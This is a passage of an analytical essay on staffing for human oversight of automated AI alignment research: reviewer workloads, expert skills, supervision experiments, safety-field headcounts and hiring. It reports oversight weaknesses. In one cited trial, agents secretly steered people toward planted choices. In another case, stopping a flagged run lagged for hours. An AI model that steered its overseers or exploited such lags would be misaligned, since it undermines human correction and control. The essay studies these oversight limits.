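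Average workloads also understate how many people a lab needs in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear them, though they would presumably work faster in a crisis. In a real incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Agents also work nights and weekends, and keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays.

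Combining evidence could remain a small team's job, because a lab needs only one overall assessment for each new model, no matter how many experiments that assessment draws on. Africa describes a disagreement about how hard the job will be. Carlsmith thinks several independent lines of evidence might make a safety case reasonably easy to verify, in which case people would mainly have to weigh that evidence. Others suspect that aligning much smarter systems will require arguments no person could have produced, and deciding whether to accept those arguments would be much harder.

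A few people can make deployment decisions, but they need time and the standing to say no. Leike described to Filan a case in which a company has a system that would earn a billion dollars a week. Most people think it is probably safe, but a few experts have doubts. The company delays for a week, then another, and the experts' tests remain inconclusive. Leike considered better measurement the obvious way to avoid this situation. Adding staff to evaluations would therefore help more than adding people to make the deployment decision.

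Human approval can also become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people worked with AI agents on research decisions. The researchers had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which discusses what people can do as AI takes over its own development, warns of reviewers who can only say "yes". Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing for this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject. Another group of people, or a trusted AI system, would have to write convincing flawed proposals.

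It is unclear which decisions labs intend to keep for people. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which. Candidates include large training runs, new deployments and any weakening of agent oversight.

### Work that has to happen outside the lab

Leike wanted auditors independent of the lab, and he told Filan that his team's main responsibility was to convince the scientific community, not itself, that a system was safe. A headcount of only the lab's team therefore leaves out the auditors and the outside scientists who would read the evidence.

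METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives some idea of how many people such audits need. It lists four contributors and took 11 weeks. If all four worked on it full time, that is 44 person-weeks, or about one person-year. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Repeating the Anthropic assessment twice a year at all five companies would take about ten full-time people, and it would answer only one question about each company.

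Auditors also need access. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR's assessment was meant to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that part was dropped midway. Such a check could have shown in 2023 whether OpenAI was keeping its 20% pledge. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' monitoring systems, so they have an interest in more outside testing, but the problem they describe is real. In September 2026 California passed a law on independent verification organisations, and a bill in the US Congress also provides for them. If such laws take effect, they will require some of this staffing.

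Auditors can use AI too, and METR does. But an auditor who relies on the lab's own model to examine that lab's work may miss the same problems the model misses. Using another company's model would help, though the two models may still make some of the same mistakes.

Counting the people one lab needs also misses duplication, because the jobs described as fixed are fixed for each lab. If five labs each need 50 people to set directions, assemble safety assessments and decide on deployment, they need 250 in total, even if their agents together do no more research than one lab's would. Sharing evaluations could reduce this number, but each company would still have to assess its own models.

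### Whether people ever leave

Bowkis and colleagues outline a programme in which people hand over primary responsibility for research to agents once the agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. The number of human researchers could then, in principle, fall to zero.

People must first establish that the agents have met the condition. A simple test against human experts won't be enough, because the relevant tasks include combining evidence and choosing research directions, where human judgment is least reliable. Any safety assessment of an agent that will do alignment research must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent. A lab may therefore need the most human evaluators just before it can do without a human evaluation team.

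In 2023, Leike said he would be excited to have AI replace him, but he also thought that people "should always stay in the loop somehow", even after they no longer understood everything the systems did.

Keeping some jobs with people doesn't determine how many people are needed. If 100 people stay while the agents' output grows a thousandfold, each person is responsible for a thousand times as much research. They still formally oversee the work, but they may not be able to change much. The share of bad proposals they can detect and stop would be a better measure of their role than headcount.

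Carlsmith allows that human labour could still contribute to safety even when AI researchers are far better than people, but how much of it a lab uses will depend on how much it slows the work. Leike thought a lab could accept some inefficiency because an internal research tool doesn't compete in a market. Pistillo and colleagues disagree, because the labs themselves compete. As agents take over more of the work, the remaining human steps account for a larger share of the delay, so each lab has a growing incentive to remove them. If they are right, labs may hand over some jobs well before AI does them better than people.

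They also write that frontier companies expect to have people fully out of the loop between 2027 and 2028. That seems to overstate the companies' plans, since OpenAI's stated goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet develop its own successor fully autonomously and that this outcome is not inevitable.

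The two end states also lead to different staffing plans. If a lab expects a handover within a few years, it can mostly rely on people who are already experts. If it expects people to stay permanently, it also has to train their successors, after AI has taken over most of the work that researchers used to learn from.

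## What the remaining people need to be good at

The number of experts a lab must keep or train depends on how much a person must know to direct and judge AI research. OpenAI's 2023 plan set the requirement fairly low. Leike told Filan that the Superalignment team particularly wanted machine-learning researchers and engineers who hadn't worked much on alignment, because he thought they could make a big difference. This fit a plan in which nearly all the remaining work after two years would be engineering, and it fit the premise that judging research is easier than doing it. Leike thought the field would already move faster if people only evaluated alignment research and left the rest to AI.

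In the same interview, Leike described his team's attempts at sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a capable model with some form of assistance and researchers compare the result with what an expert supervisor would have achieved (*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, 2026). In Leike's version, people who couldn't code used an AI assistant to look for problems in code. They "didn't even know how to ask the right questions", and he concluded that a supervisor's knowledge has to overlap with the task. He called these experiments preliminary and gave no numbers. The assistants of 2023 were also weak, and a current model would point out many bugs without being asked. A person would still have to decide whether those bugs were real and whether the model had missed others.

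Being able to code doesn't seem to be enough either. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and tell the model how to fix it. They said junior engineers often accept the code uncritically, and somebody has to rewrite it later. These are impressions, but experiments published in October 2026 are consistent with them.

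### Experiments on experts and novices

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an agent that wrote short Python functions. Each person did six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch, such as a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. People could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

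Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors (2 of 12), intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1% (8 of 14). The beginner and advanced groups were small, with six and seven people respectively. People who had used AI agents a lot did no better than people who hadn't, which suggests that subject knowledge matters more than experience with agents.

If each beginner had an independent one-in-six chance of fixing an error, five of them would do about as well as one advanced programmer. In practice it would take more than five, because beginners would tend to miss the same hard errors. People fixed the easiest errors 75% of the time and the hardest 8%.

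The table shows how far people got in the 71 tasks with a hidden error and a recorded outcome.

| What people did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more errors in other ways. Nearly everyone checked something, but they often chose the wrong check. In 23 tasks they did nothing more specific than rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its own work. For the billing function, a useful test was a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. In five tasks people produced the evidence they needed but misread it. In 79% of the tasks where people missed the error, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

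Expertise protected people less reliably on a longer task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The professionals worked with an AI agent, and the problem came from a real hiring test for data scientists. The data didn't record who had left. By default, the agent made up that record from some of the variables and then used the same variables to predict it, so the model's accuracy of over 90% was meaningless.

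People with expertise in data science scored 51% on average on questions about what they had just built, and novices scored 22%. Only two of the eight experts and none of the novices realised that the model was circular. Three experts scored zero, including one who had handed everything to three agents and run out of time before reading the result. Ma and colleagues conclude that expertise is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the work.

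Understanding the work also seemed to take time. The people who understood their work best completed 30% of the required notebook on average, and the others completed 76%. The sample is small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, planners probably shouldn't assume that an expert can supervise carefully and keep up with everything the agents produce.

Supervising is also a different skill from doing the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which domain experts oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most started by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks. Checking this way takes about as much labour as grading without the AI. The experts were happier with approaches that started from the AI's strengths and weaknesses and focused on a subset of tests, such as borderline cases or unusual answers.

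None of these experiments involved alignment research or compared alignment specialists with good machine-learning engineers who are new to the field, which is the comparison that matters most for the 2023 plan. An experienced engineer would probably notice a circular model or a leaked test answer, but might not know whether a benchmark for deception measures deception. Specialists may not know either, since Leike told Filan that experts disagreed a lot about which directions were the most promising.

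### Whether people still need research taste

MATS Research calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. The main dispute about the skills the remaining staff should have is whether people will still need research taste.

Anthropic optimistically suggested, based on its April study, that agents able to run many experiments very cheaply might "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached more directly. Evaluating results would then be more of a bottleneck than coming up with good ideas. The evidence is one success on a problem with a single numerical score, where vague starting points from people also helped a good deal.

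In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that decisions of taste take up very little of his team's time. If models are bad at them, he suggests training the models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things and filtering the results. He doesn't say how small the fraction is, which matters for staffing. If decisions of taste took 2% of the hours and people kept making all of them, output per person could rise at most fiftyfold. Superalignment's low-end target left people 0.19% of the hours for all their work, including decisions of taste.

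A reader of the essay objected that taste can't be separated from the rest of the work. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small judgments, such as what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting. If that is right, the time people spend on explicit decisions understates how much judgment the research needs, and people who check only those decisions would miss most of that judgment.

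Africa, by contrast, expects senior researchers with good taste to become more valuable as experiments become easier to run, and advises funders to stop funding people who mainly implement others' ideas. The most specific claim is the forecast that formalizing questions will need human judgment until at least September 2027.

Apart from the stalled agendas on Africa's own team, the evidence for this is mostly opinion and the lack of contrary claims. The labs claimed to be automating experiments but not the choice of what to study. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, named a lack of taste as the main constraint on alignment. Under "Quantitative evidence" for formalization, Africa wrote "Thin!" and asked readers to suggest benchmarks. Africa also allowed that taste might be mostly reasoning and search, in which case models could acquire it suddenly.

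Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since tried to measure taste directly in *TasteVal* by separating it from coding ability. A person or a model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments on one chip. The eight tasks came from AI development and included making models resist adversarial prompts. They compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

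The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. An average run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a person. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is strong evidence that models are good at choosing the next experiment when somebody has supplied the problem and a score. It is much weaker evidence about their ability to choose the problem, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results.

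In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five. The models ranked the experiments in each set before separate agents tried to run them all. AI judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

The models were worse at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did so more often than the experiment the model had written down first. The models' proposals also converged. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of one argument, whether they worked alone or in teams.

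Generating more proposals doesn't seem to solve this by itself. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They measured how well the proposals matched the papers people published in 2026. On ideas, the proposals matched those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Sets of proposals up to 17 times larger were still well below the human level.

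Matching human papers is an imperfect test of taste, since a good idea may be one that nobody else has had. So Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to rate AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and were furthest behind on expected success. AI proposals that resembled no human paper were rated lowest, so most were probably not good ideas that people had missed. The models tested included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models might do better.

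These results are less contradictory than they look, because agents in the April study and in TasteVal ran their experiments and saw which ideas worked, while nobody ran any experiments in IdeaTaste. Making many attempts can compensate for weak taste if each attempt takes few resources and a trustworthy score identifies the successes. Otherwise, somebody has to choose in advance which ideas to test. Leike's suggestion of trying many things and filtering them therefore depends on having a good filter.

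Models may be able to learn some of that advance judgment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on the task outperformed frontier models at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. This supports Leike's idea of training for taste, at least for questions that can be settled with a benchmark.

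People are slow at such predictions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), teams of five experts spent a combined total of more than 45 minutes on each pair of ideas. At that rate, splitting Kanke's 415 experiments into pairs and judging each pair once would take about 155 hours, or four weeks of one person's time. People could therefore choose among a few research programmes, but couldn't rank everything that thousands of agents propose.

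So far, people seem to make the larger decisions at labs. Kanke cites an assessment of four frontier labs in which METR saw no sign that any lab left its research agenda or its budget to agents. This is consistent with Africa's forecast, but the forecast depends mainly on formalization, which none of these benchmarks tests.

### When the experts are wrong too

Hiring experts with good taste helps only as far as their judgment is sound. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though the rule is hard to write down. On other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a small experiment implies about a much larger model, experts may all err in the same direction, so their consensus is weak evidence.

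Experience doesn't necessarily fix this, because people learn to judge well partly by finding out when they were wrong. In the Python study, people fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their solutions had failed, though they had also had more practice by then. Alignment researchers can't safely get this kind of feedback about a powerful model.

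Qualified people often disagree even about ordinary AI research. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant training compared pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. Two people who read the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants agreed with an AI judge 68% of the time. The AI judge was therefore a reasonable stand-in for the group, but the experiment can't show whether the group was right.

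Bowkis and colleagues list several ways to improve human judgment:

- Labs could select judges carefully and train them.
- They could make review easier, for instance by requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work.
- They could use adversarial review or structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

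The Delphi method keeps a confident colleague from swaying the group, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone already shares. Bowkis and colleagues consider all these measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They think labs may also need scalable oversight.

Selecting judges by ability also requires a way to measure it. Leike described one to Filan, in which a lab inserts a subtle flaw into a good piece of work and sees how often people notice it with different kinds of AI help. Experts don't have to agree on what good work is, only that the altered version is worse. But to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who catches 60% of flaws from one who catches 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, a lab would have to show each of them about 95 flawed samples. That would take each judge 16 hours at ten minutes a sample, or 95 days if each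 sample were a research project that took a day to review. Labs could therefore screen people fairly quickly on short tasks, but could hardly screen them at all on the long ones where judgment matters most.

Bowkis and colleagues also want tests of how much AI assistance helps non-experts. One version uses tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a layperson can't, and treats the specialist's answer as correct. This is sandwiching again, and Leike's doubts about it apply. The experts will sometimes be wrong, and alignment researchers are few, expensive and often in disagreement. Such a test can show whether assistance raises novices to the level of experts, but not whether that level is high enough. The other version has non-experts redo finished research, which avoids part of the problem because the results are already known.

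AI assistance has had mixed results so far. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people who consulted an AI model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. Its own two studies tested ways to improve on plain consultation. One showed people opposing arguments, and the other gave some participants AI-written advice on how to research a question. Experts judged much of that advice unhelpful.

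Tests like these also need a lot of labour. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared nine kinds of AI assistance for fact-checkers against no assistance, and recruited for 256 hours of rating in each of the ten experiments, or 2,560 hours in all. Anthropic paid the human researchers in its August study $150 an hour. At that rate, the same programme with alignment researchers would cost about $384,000. A large lab could afford this, but the work would take more than a person-year from a scarce group of experts.

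Labs arguably need to do something like this anyway. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, treats human oversight as another stage of verification whose reliability someone has to establish. It notes that projects often offer a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person checks or how their accuracy is tracked.

### Skills from other fields

Some of the skills that alignment lacks are better developed in other fields. Bowkis and colleagues look to safety assurance and forecasting for help with combining related evidence. Safety assurance specialists, who write safety cases, use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams, with probabilities attached, of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a diagram would show that ten papers relying on the same theory share a point of failure, but someone would still have to know the papers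 well enough to draw the connections.

Forecasters also combine correlated judgments, with the advantage that events eventually show whether they were right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents by having them predict sets of related events. A lab could test people the same way, which would give it some evidence about whose probabilities to trust in an overall safety assessment. Skill at predicting test results wouldn't guarantee good judgment about a model unlike any before it, but it seems a better guide than seniority.

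The need for statistics is more immediate. A good statistician could have spotted the lucky random seeds in the April study and the insensitive check on general abilities in the August study without knowing much about alignment.

The need for skill in theoretical computer science is less certain. Leike wanted more theoretical work on scalable oversight and how models generalise. He thought people who attempted it would "at the very least" be good at evaluating an automated researcher's attempts. Africa advised funders to plan on needing human theorists for longer than human experimenters. Since the Navier–Stokes proof, that advice probably holds for formalisation but not for proving theorems.

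The remaining people also need software engineering and management skills. According to MATS Research, people who put safety methods into production at frontier companies need senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. For example, they have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. They would also have to deal with problems like that of the April method, which worked on small models but failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Africa suggests considering managers and others who have thought hard about how to organise people to do good work, since the job increasingly consists of organising agents.

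Recruiting from these fields would enlarge the pool of candidates, but labs would still need alignment expertise. A safety engineer who can't follow the experiments is much like Leike's non-coders, who had help available but didn't know what to ask. The engineer would need either some training in machine learning or a colleague from that field, and a lab that chose to add a colleague would have to count two people for the job.

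## How many people work on AI safety now

Labs would recruit most of these people from the AI safety field or train them with its help, but the size of that field is uncertain. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most detailed count, estimated in September 2025 that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. An FTE is one person's full-time work, so two half-time researchers count as one. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

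Technical AI safety is broader than alignment research. The 600 include people who test models for dangerous abilities, protect AI systems from attack, forecast AI progress or run training programmes. The number doing alignment research must be smaller, but the count doesn't include a separate figure for it.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. McAleese calls the final figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess". The estimates for the active organisations add up to 604 FTEs, and more than half of these organisations have five people or fewer.

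About 100 of the 604 work at three organisations that mainly evaluate models: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. That seems a reasonable base for the independent auditing that Leike wanted. Another 12 work in active groups listed under theoretical research or agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed agents reason. If Africa is right that formalizing questions is the main constraint on automation, 12 is very few, though people in other groups also do some of this work.

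The growth figures are less reliable than the total. McAleese estimated that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, but assumed that every organisation had been its current size since it was founded. Google DeepMind therefore counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader familiar with the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in it, while the model gave about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower than it was.

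The doubling since 2022 is hard to interpret for a related reason: the new list includes more organisations. Those that already existed in 2022 now have 386 people. If 386 is used as the 2022 total, the increase to 604 is 56%, not 100%. The real increase was probably larger than 56%, because many of those organisations will have grown since 2022.

### What the count misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without calling it that, or split their time between safety and other topics. The researcher also noted that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the Berkeley group had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Other errors make the count too high. The non-technical list includes 25 people at a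 Cambridge centre, but someone who works there said that perhaps a quarter of its work is relevant to the risks of very advanced AI.

Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the technical field had under 50 people in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for 2016 was over 100. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who were already in the field. If so, the true number is probably 50–100% higher than the current total, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the new model gives higher figures for early years and that the new list has more organisations. The new model explains some of the revision, but adding organisations to the list is the kind of late discovery the reader described.

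*AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also suggests an undercount. It reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from the training organisation BlueDot Impact now have full-time AI safety roles, almost as many as McAleese's 1,100 for the whole field, technical and non-technical. BlueDot has existed only since 2021 and is unlikely to have taught nine-tenths of the field, so either McAleese's total is too low, 80,000 Hours uses a much wider definition of a safety role, or both.

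There doesn't seem to be a good count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of material on hiring in the field published by late April, lists a reliable 2026 headcount as missing information. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has said that the organisation commissioned newer estimates but that nobody has published them. From knowing the field's organisations, Todd is fairly confident that the number of people working on misalignment is "thousands rather than tens of thousands". McAleese's trend would give only about 730 technical FTEs by September 2026. Todd's figure may be higher because it includes people who spend only part of their time on the problem.

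### The large labs and the UK institute

The uncertainty matters most for the large labs, because they have the strongest models and would run most of the automated research. McAleese gives a combined figure of 85 technical people for the three leading labs, about one in seven of the total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that a broader group, the people who focus on AI safety, might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the underlying figures of about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

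| Organisation | McAleese, September 2025 | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | About 170 together with Google DeepMind, March 2026 (what remains of Olson's total after the other two) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical, 10 governance | 30–50 in August 2024; "40+" according to a reader in 2025 |
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 governance | About 200, March 2026 |
| xAI | Not listed | Two or three, March 2026 |
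| Meta | 5 | None found |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 technical, 25 governance | None found |

The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. Six months of hiring can't explain much of that, so the definitions must differ. McAleese counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define a safety role, which could cover alignment research, attacking models to find weaknesses, preventing abuse by users, and policy. The higher figure fits Leike's remark in 2023 that a hundred or even hundreds of people at OpenAI were working on aligning current models. The lower one fits a former researcher's statement, reported in August 2024, that nearly half of OpenAI's staff on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left (Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*).

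The right number for a staffing plan is probably between McAleese's 85 and the broader count of 373. A person who investigates abusive accounts can't easily switch to judging research on deception, but an engineer who has trained production models to refuse harmful requests might be very useful. Using 373 instead of 85 would raise the estimate of the technical field to about 900, the bottom of the range that the reader inferred from past revisions.

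Google DeepMind has said more than the others about the size of its team. In 2024 a member of the team put it at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted, and said it had grown 39% the previous year and 37% so far that year. Extrapolating at 37% a year gives 56 to 94 people by August 2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, and write that it now focuses more on getting its work into production. So even the people in the narrower count aren't all available to build or supervise an automated researcher.

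### Safety research elsewhere

Paper counts give some idea of how much safety work the headcounts leave out. A public tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The number rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of that year's accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), not yet including NeurIPS.

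They then searched the full texts for links to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had such a link. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 they could retrieve). Dedicated organisations publish more each year, but researchers elsewhere account for most of the growth in papers.

If each of the 804 papers without a link in 2026 took half a person-year, which is a guess, together they would represent about 400 FTEs, two-thirds of McAleese's technical total. A few of these authors belong to university groups that McAleese already counts. Conference papers also exaggerate the role of outsiders, because dedicated organisations publish much of their work as blog posts, reports and preprints, and because the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

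The topics these researchers study are a bigger problem for recruiting. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability, 164 on scalable oversight, 34 on scheming and deception, and nine on control. The interpretability count is encouraging, since the plans need people who can examine a model's internals. But few researchers at these conferences have published on the methods that are supposed to let a small staff supervise thousands of agents.

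### People entering the field

Many more people are in training than hold the jobs McAleese counted. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000–2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. These programmes usually last a few months, and participants do research with a mentor. 80,000 Hours reports that two organisations that run such programmes estimate about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others. There would therefore be more than three times as many research fellows in a single year as people working in the technical field in 2025.

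Many AI safety programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many don't fill all their places. At least some are still expanding. MATS, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, added an autumn cohort and now runs three cohorts a year (MATS 2026).

Fellows do useful work while they train. If each of 2,000 research fellows worked for ten weeks, the length of the autumn MATS programme, they would contribute about 385 person-years, well over half of what McAleese's 604 people do in a year. But most of that labour comes from beginners, and it takes some of their mentors' time.

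How many of them stay is unclear. The usual figure is 80%, and one source for it is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analysed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged the profiles by eye with help from AI tools. Clay calls the result directional.
- The sample contains only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to do so.
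- It includes some current participants, who haven't had a chance to leave.
- About 11% did another fellowship afterwards. That may count as staying in the field, but it isn't a permanent job.
- A third of the profiles came from MATS, which is unusually prestigious.

MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, which supports the figure for MATS itself. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the rate across all fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of the sample, or 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, where some of them may be making AI more capable.

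The 80% retention rate is also hard to reconcile with the headcounts. Eighty per cent of 2,000 research fellows is 1,600 people, but McAleese's trend implies growth of only about 130 technical FTEs a year. Fellowships have expanded quickly, so 2026 may be very different from earlier years. If it isn't, most of the new fellows must be going to employers that McAleese doesn't count, taking another fellowship or leaving the field. The rate was measured when programmes were smaller and may not apply to a cohort this large.

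### Enough for which plan?

Leike expected Superalignment to need a team of at most 100 people. Three labs could each recruit a team of that size from the 600 people in technical AI safety, and half the field could stay in their current jobs. But reading 1% of what 10,000 agents write would take 3,800 people, more than six times the whole field. Even if the true size of the field were 1,200, it could supply less than a third of those readers.

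The fellows may not be able to fill much of that gap, because the experiments on hidden errors in code suggest that not every trained person could do the reading. Beginners in those experiments fixed far fewer errors than advanced programmers did.

The existing field also couldn't produce the volume of research that Leike described. The 604 people would do about 140 years of research a week with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, which is a seventh of the low end of Leike's target. Staff report that gain with Anthropic's internal models, which most of the 604 can't use. With the same gain, the 85 people at the three leading labs would produce about 20 years a week. The broader group of 373 would produce about 86, even if all of them did alignment research.

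Access to models matters as much as the number of people. In a 2025 recruitment post, Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that frontier models and large amounts of computing power let it do research that would be hard to do elsewhere, and that people were by far its biggest bottleneck. Outsiders can still do a good deal. Most of Anthropic's August study used publicly available models, and Anthropic's outside fellows helped discover that one model can pass traits to another through apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. OpenAI (2026) began a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in September. But the test of automated training on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 needed a model that only Anthropic had.

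The other limit is the number of people able to direct research, and none of these counts separates senior from junior staff. In the earlier example, five labs needed a total of 250 fairly senior people with access to unreleased models to direct research and decide on deployment. McAleese counted 90 technical safety staff, including junior people, across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. The labs could try to hire the rest from elsewhere, but senior staff are already scarce, and taking them would leave fewer people to audit the labs or train newcomers.

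The amount of AI labour will probably also grow faster than the field. At 21% a year, the number of technical staff doubles in just over three and a half years. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which would mean about 75-fold growth over the same period. Each person would then have to supervise the AI work done with nearly 40 times as much computing power. If 1,600 of the 2026 research fellows took full-time technical jobs, the field would grow by a factor of 3.7 in a year, slightly faster than computing capacity, which grows by a factor of 3.3. The field would have to add about 5,000 more people the following year to keep pace.

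## Whether employers are hiring the people the plans need

Training more people only helps if employers hire them for the jobs that AI leaves to people. The most detailed evidence on what employers want comes from MATS, which interviewed them in 2024 and again in late 2025. Its reports divide the workforce into three types:

- An Iterator runs experiments quickly, usually on a research agenda that somebody else has set.
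- A Connector creates new agendas, using theory to decide which experiments matter.
- An Amplifier understands the research but mainly manages people and projects.

Experienced researchers often fit more than one type. Automation threatens Iterators' work first. Connectors do most of the work that Africa expects AI to take over last, such as setting directions and formalizing questions.

### MATS's interviews in 2024 and 2025

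In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. Safety teams at the large labs most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first. Most of them existed to pursue one Connector's ideas and had little use for a second. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, because their founders could no longer manage everyone.

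Hardly any employers were looking for Connectors, although many MATS applicants hoped to become one. In a reply to a reader, one of the report's authors described a typical request: 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors, or about 2–3% of the hires.

MATS Research held another 23 interviews in late 2025. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the daily experimental work. They expected demand for junior people who carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years, or between late 2027 and 2030. In comments on the report, MATS added that labs now want someone closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least an Iterator with "extreme research taste".

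Employers may value Connectors more without needing more of them. Suppose AI lets five Iterators do the work of the 50 in the 2024 request. The team would then need one manager instead of ten but still need one or two Connectors, who would make up 14–25% of a team of seven or eight. If the employer keeps all 50 Iterators and runs ten times as many experiments, it may need ten times as many good ideas, and so 10 to 20 Connectors. The interviews don't show which case employers have in mind.

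They are also a weak basis for measuring change. MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It doesn't report how many organisations gave each answer, and the second round included more governance work than the first. MATS also trains people for these employers, so it has an interest in the findings.

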